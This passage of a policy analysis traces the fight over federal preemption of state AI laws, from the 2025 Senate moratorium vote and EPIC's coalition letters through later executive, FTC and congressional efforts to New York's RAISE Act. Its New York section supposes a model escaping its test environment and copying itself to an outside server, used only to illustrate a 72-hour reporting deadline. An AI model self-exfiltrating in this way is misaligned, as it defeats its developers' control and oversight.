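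R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* took the opposite view. R Street, the think tank that first proposed a moratorium, expected states to stretch the exemption to cover laws that were really about AI. Tennessee could also have argued that a law against imitating voices necessarily burdens the tools that imitate them, so the burden was proportionate to the law's purpose. EPIC's reading seems more natural, because "disproportionate" suggests a comparison between AI and other technologies. Under either reading, companies could have raised a new defence in court, and a singer suing them might have settled rather than pay to contest it.

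### The joint letters

Advocacy groups sent at least six joint letters to Congress about the moratorium in six weeks.

| Date (2025) | Organisers | Addressee | Signers | Did EPIC sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Demand Progress | House leaders and members of Congress | Over 140 | Yes |
| 21 May | Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | Congressional leaders | 77 | The announcement does not list signers |
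| 12 June | Leadership Conference | Senators | 60 | Yes |
| 25 June | Demand Progress | Senate leaders and members | Over 140 | Yes |
| 28 June | The same four groups as on 21 May | Senate | Over 140 | The announcement does not list signers |
| 30 June | Common Sense Media, Encode, Young People's Alliance, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Senate leaders and members | Over 130 | No |

EPIC does not appear to have organised any of the letters against the moratorium. In its statement of 21 May, EPIC (2025) wrote that it had "joined" the letter from Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. The totals in the table can't be added together, because many groups signed more than one letter. For example, Demand Progress signed the Leadership Conference's letter, and the Leadership Conference signed both of Demand Progress's letters.

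Demand Progress's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) argued that states were dealing with harms that Congress had ignored. The groups cited news reports of chatbots holding sexual conversations with minors, biased medical software and fake intimate images of women and girls. These reports are evidence that AI does harm, but not that state laws reduce it. The groups also called the provision "total immunity" and wrote that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and remain unaccountable. They repeated this in June, after the House had exempted criminal laws. Demand Progress's second letter mostly copied the first, but it also accused Cruz of "budgetary blackmail" and rejected any version of the moratorium.

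The Leadership Conference connected state laws to particular harms, including misidentification by facial recognition. Colorado, Washington and Virginia require independent testing or accuracy standards for the technology, and the moratorium might have stopped them from enforcing those requirements. Six of the seven people in known cases of police misidentification were Black, and a 2019 federal study found more false matches for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones. Seven cases are too few to measure how often police make such mistakes, but the federal study supports the concern about bias.

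The children's groups argued from experience with social media. Common Sense Media (2025), which rates media for families, accused Congress of letting companies use children as "guinea pigs" for years and urged it not to do so again with AI. In its letter of 30 June, the coalition attacked the compromise on the same ground as EPIC. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, the coalition's members wrote that many child safety laws "burden AI systems by design" because states had passed them in response to AI and algorithms.

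### Competition with China and the missing federal rules

Supporters of the moratorium argued that state laws would slow American companies down while the United States was competing with China. They often cited the more than 1,000 AI bills before state legislatures that year. Cruz collected endorsements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. In it, the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, complained about the cost of a patchwork of state laws. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the moratorium a compromise that put getting regulation right ahead of passing it quickly.

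EPIC's Kara Williams and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America had answered many of these points in May in *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium* (2025). They wrote that many of the 1,000 bills would only set up task forces or fund the government's own use of AI. Most bills also fail. Inside Global Tech counted dozens of AI laws that states enacted in 2024 and 2025. Colorado's was the only broad one of its kind, and it covered only high-stakes decisions, such as housing and health care. Williams and Winters also argued that clear rules help careful companies, which otherwise lose out to rivals that skip testing.

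Neither side had good evidence about competition. Supporters did not show that any state law had caused an American company to fall behind a Chinese one. The state privacy enforcers noted that California had strict privacy laws and one of the world's largest economies, but its economy might have grown just as fast, or faster, without those laws. The startups' complaint about costs was more concrete, though some laws exempt small companies.

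The two sides disagreed most about what Congress would do during a moratorium. After the Senate vote, Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, argued in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025) that a pause "wouldn't eliminate oversight" but would give Congress time to write a single national framework. He called the vote a major setback for American leadership in AI and urged Congress to reconsider the moratorium as a separate bill. Obernolte had told a House hearing that he wanted the pause to last months, not years.

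Opponents replied that nothing in the bill required Congress to write that framework. Williams and Winters said their organisations had been asking for a comprehensive privacy law for more than 25 years. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance argued that a moratorium would give technology companies "all the leverage to stop federal legislation". His argument is persuasive because companies facing fifty sets of state rules have a reason to accept a federal law, and they have much less reason once Congress has suspended those rules. Passing the federal rules and the preemption together would have avoided this problem, but a shorter moratorium that ended only if Congress failed to act would not have.

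The moratorium also failed the test EPIC had applied to ADPPA, because it offered no federal protections to compare with state ones. Fitzgerald made a similar point after the vote, when she called the proposal "misguided from the start" and mentioned the lack of federal rules.

### The vote of 1 July and its causes

Blackburn abandoned the compromise on the evening of 30 June and filed an amendment with Cantwell to delete the moratorium. Early the next morning the Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against. The Senate had never adopted the compromise, so the amendment removed the ten-year version.

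The result makes opposition look more uniform than it was. The outcome depended on a few Republicans, especially Blackburn. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, published by The Verge, reports that the moratorium seemed to have enough votes on the morning of 30 June. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul then joined the 47 Democrats, bringing the votes for deletion to 50, and Susan Collins provided the majority. Once Cruz was certain to lose, other Republicans had little reason to vote with him. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, said support had "utterly collapsed" and attributed Tillis's vote to his practice of opposing all amendments.

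Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) gave advocacy groups much of the credit for the moratorium's defeat. It reported that their warnings about the $42 billion brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian, and that they quickly attacked the compromise's loophole. Blackburn shared the children's groups' letter publicly on 28 June, which is direct evidence that a senator used one of the letters. But the letter did not stop her from making a compromise deal with Cruz the next day.

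Republican staffers and lobbyists told Nguyen that two conservative activists, the podcaster Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis, were entirely responsible for the reversal. On 30 June the pair spent hours on Bannon's programme urging listeners to call their senators. Davis claimed that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. He also lobbied Trump's team to keep the president silent, and Trump never publicly endorsed the moratorium. Bannon said he had spoken to Blackburn that morning and encouraged her not to compromise, but her office disputed that he had persuaded her. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) also emphasised conservatives, though it described a weeks-long campaign that included governors, legislators and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

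Blackburn's explanation fits both accounts. She said the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The advocacy groups had talked about children and artists, and Davis had warned that AI companies would "cancel conservatives".

State officials had been applying pressure for longer. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 attorneys general and 260 state legislators opposed the moratorium. Their opposition was not enough by itself, since as of 30 June the moratorium still seemed likely to pass, but it made defecting easier for a Republican senator. The opposition was also partly the advocates' work. Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* reported that the coalition, Encode, Common Sense and other groups had organised the legislators' letter.

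Marjorie Taylor Greene, a House Republican from Georgia, admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, and she threatened to vote against the final version if the moratorium stayed. The House had passed the bill by a single vote in May, so her threat gave senators who cared mainly about Trump's tax cuts a reason to drop the moratorium, whatever they thought of AI. No senator is on record as voting for that reason.

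EPIC's influence is much harder to find. Its name is on three letters, Williams co-wrote a detailed reply to the industry's arguments, and Fitzgerald and Butler issued statements. The office of Cantwell, a leading opponent, cited "Demand Progress and 144 organizations" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation*, a total that included EPIC. But the office did not list EPIC separately there, or quote it among the groups that criticised the compromise on 30 June. AP and Nguyen did not mention EPIC either. EPIC's best argument, about the burden test, had appeared elsewhere the night before.

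EPIC may have advised Senate staff in private, which would leave little public trace. Better evidence of its influence would be a senator or aide who credited EPIC, or an amendment that followed its wording. EPIC claimed no credit. In its *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), Fitzgerald thanked Blackburn, Collins, Cantwell and Ed Markey, the Massachusetts Democrat who had worked with Cantwell on an earlier amendment to delete the provision.

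On 4 July, Trump signed the bill without the moratorium. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Later that year, supporters tried to revive the moratorium in the annual defence bill.

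## Efforts to override state AI laws since the moratorium failed

Six weeks after President Trump signed the tax bill without the moratorium, the Justice Department began collecting complaints about state laws. Its *Request for Information on State Laws Having Significant Adverse Effects* (2025), published on 15 August, asked which state laws burden commerce in other states, whether existing federal authority might already preempt them, and what Congress or an agency could do about them. The request did not mention AI, but trade groups used it to complain about state AI and privacy laws.

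In reply, EPIC (2025) led a joint comment to the department, dated 15 September, with 46 signers. They were 33 current or former state legislators from 20 states and 13 groups, including EPIC itself, the Consumer Federation of America and Public Knowledge. In barely a page of argument, the signers cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. They also relied on the presumption against preemption and on Brandeis's remark about states as laboratories, which Trump had echoed to the nation's governors in 2017. They asked the department to withdraw its request.

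The signers denied that state policymaking "undermines Federalism", a broader claim than the department had made. The department had used similar words only about a few states projecting their "regulatory preferences" onto all the others. That complaint has some substance. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, told the department that businesses facing more than 18 privacy laws must either follow the strictest one nationwide or pay for technology that locates each user. EPIC's coalition did not address this cost. However, a state law can be constitutional even if it imposes costs in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

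Other submitters named the laws they wanted removed. According to EPIC, the Software & Information Industry Association urged the department to use "all available tools" and singled out Maryland's privacy law and children's privacy and safety laws in California and New York. Unacast, a data broker, suggested that Congress preempt state bans on selling people's precise location. *AFP Provides DOJ with Roadmap to Helping States Remove Regulatory Barriers*, from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, called for a moratorium on state AI legislation.

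### The defence bill of November 2025

The first new attempt came from Congress. Cruz had said in September that his moratorium was "not at all dead", and in November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, planned to add a version of it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress passes this defence bill every year, which makes it attractive to sponsors of unrelated provisions. Trump backed the plan. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) dated the start of the attempt to 20 November and noted that the sponsors had not published their text.

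Demand Progress organised the largest letter against preempting state AI laws through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The letter, dated 19 November, went to both parties' leaders in the House and Senate and to the senior members of the two armed services committees. More than 250 groups signed it, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*, and EPIC was one of them.

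The signers repeated much of what Demand Progress had written in May and June, but they added a useful point about general laws. A state can apply its ordinary discrimination law to a hiring program only if its investigators can find out how the program works, and rules specific to AI often give them that access. Blocking those rules could therefore weaken laws that preemption left in place. The signers' list of protections that the provision "would" invalidate was less well supported, because they had no published text to check.

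State officials also wrote to Congress. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) cites two of their letters. On 24 November, 300 state policymakers wrote to members of both chambers in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published. The next day, 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders through their national association. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reported that Scalise conceded early in December that the defence bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption. The letters probably helped, but the plan had other problems. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, EPIC's director, Butler (2025), wrote that neither the bipartisan leaders drafting the bill nor the wider Senate supported the plan, and that prominent Republican governors opposed it.

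### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He used it to tell five parts of the government to pressure states or prepare other means of preemption, but the order itself did not preempt any state law. Butler responded to each instruction four days later.

| Who must act | Legal mechanism | Butler's answer |
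|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | A task force to challenge state AI laws in court as burdens on interstate commerce, as preempted by existing federal rules, or as otherwise unlawful | The department has no standing to sue over these laws and can only join cases that others bring |
| Commerce Department | A list of "onerous" state AI laws; states on it lose broadband money not needed for building networks | Existing law probably does not allow this, since Cruz had sought legislation to do it |
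| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | A proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | The FCC regulates communications providers, not AI companies |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A statement explaining when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | No state has such a law, and the ban would not preempt one |
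| White House advisers | A recommended bill for Congress | Uniform standards for AI are hard to write |

Butler also said that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He was right, but the word came from the title of an earlier draft, and Trump did not claim that power in the signed order. Butler's argument about broadband money is plausible but indirect, because Cruz's bill shows only that Cruz thought new legislation was useful, not that the Commerce Department had no power without it. Trump limited the funding condition to what federal law allows, which leaves the courts to decide whether the department has that power.

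Butler overstated the standing problem. The federal government has sued states over their laws before, and in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) it persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down most of the challenged parts of a state immigration law. In that case, though, it could rely on a detailed federal immigration statute. No comparable federal statute covers AI, so the task force has more trouble finding a federal law that conflicts with the state one than getting into court.

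In the order, Trump told his advisers that the bill they recommend should not preempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the bill, so the task force could still challenge a child safety law.

In September, before the order, the FCC had opened an inquiry that raised preemption of state AI laws as part of a proceeding about building wired networks. EPIC, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and Free Press filed a joint comment on 18 December 2025. According to EPIC (2026), they argued that Congress had never given the FCC jurisdiction over the question. EPIC filed a similar comment alone on 15 January 2026, in a proceeding about wireless networks. A bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general had raised objections with the FCC on 17 December, according to Robinson+Cole's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to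 Preempt State Laws Regulating AI*.

### The January letter and the March framework

Supporters of preemption now had the president's backing, but Congress had still not passed a statute. In Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to members of Congress dated 28 January, 43 groups asked for a temporary federal override of state laws specific to AI. Americans for Prosperity signed first and appears to have organised the letter. NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association and R Street also signed.

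The signers repeated the startups' complaint about the cost of a patchwork of state laws and added that a few states could set rules for the whole country. They promised that existing laws would continue to apply while Congress wrote a national framework. But they did not say how long the override should last, which state laws it should cover, or what would happen if Congress failed to act. Opponents had found that last gap in the 2025 moratorium too.

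The White House published its own recommendations on 20 March. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) describes them as more than two dozen bullet points with no detail on how to turn them into law. The administration wanted Congress to preempt state laws that undermine the national strategy for AI "dominance", but leave in place general consumer protection laws and laws that protect children.

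EPIC replied the same day with *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), which noted that the framework, a request for Congress to legislate, changes no federal or state law. EPIC's more useful criticism was that the framework's exceptions did not mention state privacy laws or the AI laws that states had passed in response to new risks. Keeping only general laws may leave people with little protection. Just Security observed that companies facing lawsuits over chatbots and suicide already argue that general product liability law does not cover chatbots, because chatbots are services, and that developers owe their users no duty of care.

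### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statement is the administration's fullest attempt to find preemption in an existing law. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The commission reasons that people expect accurate and objective answers from AI, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers its system towards an ideological goal. By this reasoning, a company would break federal law by obeying a state law that forced it to do so. The FTC concludes that such a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", and gives Colorado's AI Act as its example.

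Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, finds that it marks down older people, and adjusts the rankings to comply with a state law against algorithmic discrimination. Under the FTC's theory, the company may have misled employers who expected an unadjusted prediction of performance. But according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the commission says companies can avoid deception by disclosing clearly and repeatedly that their systems put other objectives first. The company could therefore adjust its rankings, tell employers so, and obey both state and federal law. That removes the conflict on which the FTC's theory depends, unless the state also prohibits the disclosure.

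No other route to preemption looks better. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* explains that Section 5 of the FTC Act has no express preemption clause and does not occupy the whole field of consumer protection, since every state has its own consumer protection law. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is not an EPIC ally, also told the commission that implied preemption fits the Act poorly.

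In a comment it filed alone on 31 July, EPIC wrote that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law" by reinterpreting Section 5, and that preempting state AI laws requires legislation. EPIC is right that the FTC cannot preempt state laws with a policy statement, which is what Trump had asked for, because a policy statement announces how an agency reads the law and does not bind courts. EPIC's claim would be wrong if it also covered formal rules. IAPP's *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws?* reports that in the 1980s the commission issued a formal rule against certain debt collection tactics, which overrode state laws only where they directly conflicted with it, and that a federal appeals court upheld the rule.

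EPIC also argued that obeying a state law cannot deceive anyone, because reasonable consumers expect companies to follow the law. This is less convincing, because an employer may expect the software's maker to obey the law and still not know that a law changed the rankings. EPIC made a stronger argument from the FTC's own record. In its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the commission objected that the company had failed to test the accuracy of its facial recognition system, which harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers in particular. Testing for bias would have made that system more accurate, whereas the proposed statement treats correcting bias as a likely source of inaccuracy.

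Other opponents filed separately. EFF (2026) submitted a joint comment to the FTC with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, without EPIC. The three groups also objected on First Amendment grounds that the FTC would become the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) rejected the premise that AI outputs are naturally neutral and reliable. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November.

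### Colorado rewrites its law before a ruling

Colorado had already replaced its 2024 AI act when the FTC used it as its example, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department had both challenged the act in court. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the new law relies mainly on notifying consumers, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

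The lawsuits may not have caused the change, because Colorado's legislature had already postponed the act once, in 2025. But the law's opponents got much of what preemption would have given them without the administration having to defend its theory before a judge. EPIC's legal argument does not protect a state law if legislators choose to amend it instead of defending it. As of late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling.

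EPIC has since tried to recover some of what it lost in Colorado. In October, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay filed a joint comment on the state's draft rules for the new law. According to EPIC, Williams testified that many of the rules would let companies that use automated decision systems avoid responsibility for harm.

### The Obernolte-Trahan proposals

In spring 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had helped defeat the moratorium, negotiated over federal preemption with Jay Obernolte, one of the moratorium's leading defenders. On 21 May, 47 groups wrote to Trahan and urged her to withdraw from the talks (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). The Tech Oversight Project, the first signer, appears to have organised the letter. EPIC did not sign it. The groups asked for a federal baseline that would leave state laws intact, and warned that a deal would "irrevocably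 mar" Trahan's record on digital safety.

She and Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act in mid-June. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, took the negotiations as a sign that preemption would need bipartisan support, whatever the president and the courts did.

Demand Progress organised another letter that month with more than 130 groups, addressed to the Republican and Democratic leaders of Congress. Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* names seven signers besides Demand Progress. EPIC is not among them, so its role is unclear. The groups objected that the bill would freeze state regulation for three years to address a patchwork of state laws that "has not materialized". They argued that states had passed few regulatory laws on AI and had deliberately made them consistent. This answers the startups'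 complaint better than the constitutional argument EPIC's coalition had given the Justice Department, because it addresses the cost of compliance, though a comparison of the laws themselves would strengthen it.

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would limit state power more narrowly. According to Broadband Breakfast, Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill's savings clauses would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors and states' own purchasing rules.

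In a letter on 16 September, 20 groups and five individuals asked the Senate's leaders and members for a "strong floor" that left states free to go further. They also wanted the government to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter and appears to have organised it; EPIC did not sign. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. Nothing shows that the letter caused the change, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported in December that the revised bill does not set the binding federal safety standards the signers wanted.

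### New York's 72-hour rule

New York's RAISE Act shows how much the revision matters. From 1 January 2027, AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days. If one of these developers learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a model has escaped its test environment and copied itself to an outside server, it must report the incident to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Suppose also that Congress passes the FRONTIER Act with a federal deadline of 15 days.

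The original Section 9(b) would probably preempt New York's rule, because incident reporting is one of the three listed areas and the rule applies to developers. The savings clauses would not protect the rule, because it is specific to AI and does not concern minors, purchasing or the businesses that use a model. New York's best argument would rest on the word "new". If "new" covers only obligations that a state creates after the federal law takes effect, the RAISE Act might survive because the state passed it earlier. If "new" covers anything beyond the federal requirements, the developer could ignore Thursday's deadline and wait until the fifteenth day.

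Under Trahan's floor, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive if it counts as more protective. A shorter deadline gives officials more time to warn others or contain the damage, and a developer that reports to both governments within 72 hours satisfies both laws. The comparison is harder if the federal law has a longer deadline but, for instance, covers more kinds of incident or requires a fuller account of what went wrong. A judge who compared only the deadlines would keep New York's rule, but one who compared the two reporting systems as a whole might not.

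Broadband Breakfast, previewing a 1 December panel at which Butler was due to speak, asked who would make that comparison and whether the test would satisfy EPIC. If courts decided, a developer could miss the Thursday deadline and argue afterwards that the federal law had displaced it, so New York might wait years for an answer. An agency could instead rule in advance. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal agency, now the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, already determines whether a state's financial privacy law gives people greater protection.

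The obvious candidate to approve state AI laws is the new regulator that, according to Transformer, the revised bill would create inside the Commerce Department. In December 2025, Trump ordered the same department to list "onerous" state AI laws. A regulator there could approve New York's rule under one president and reject it under the next. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a state law stand until a court finds it weaker than the federal one, instead of requiring the state to get approval first.

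Neither version of the bill had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 9925 will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and any new version will start in a House with a Democratic majority.
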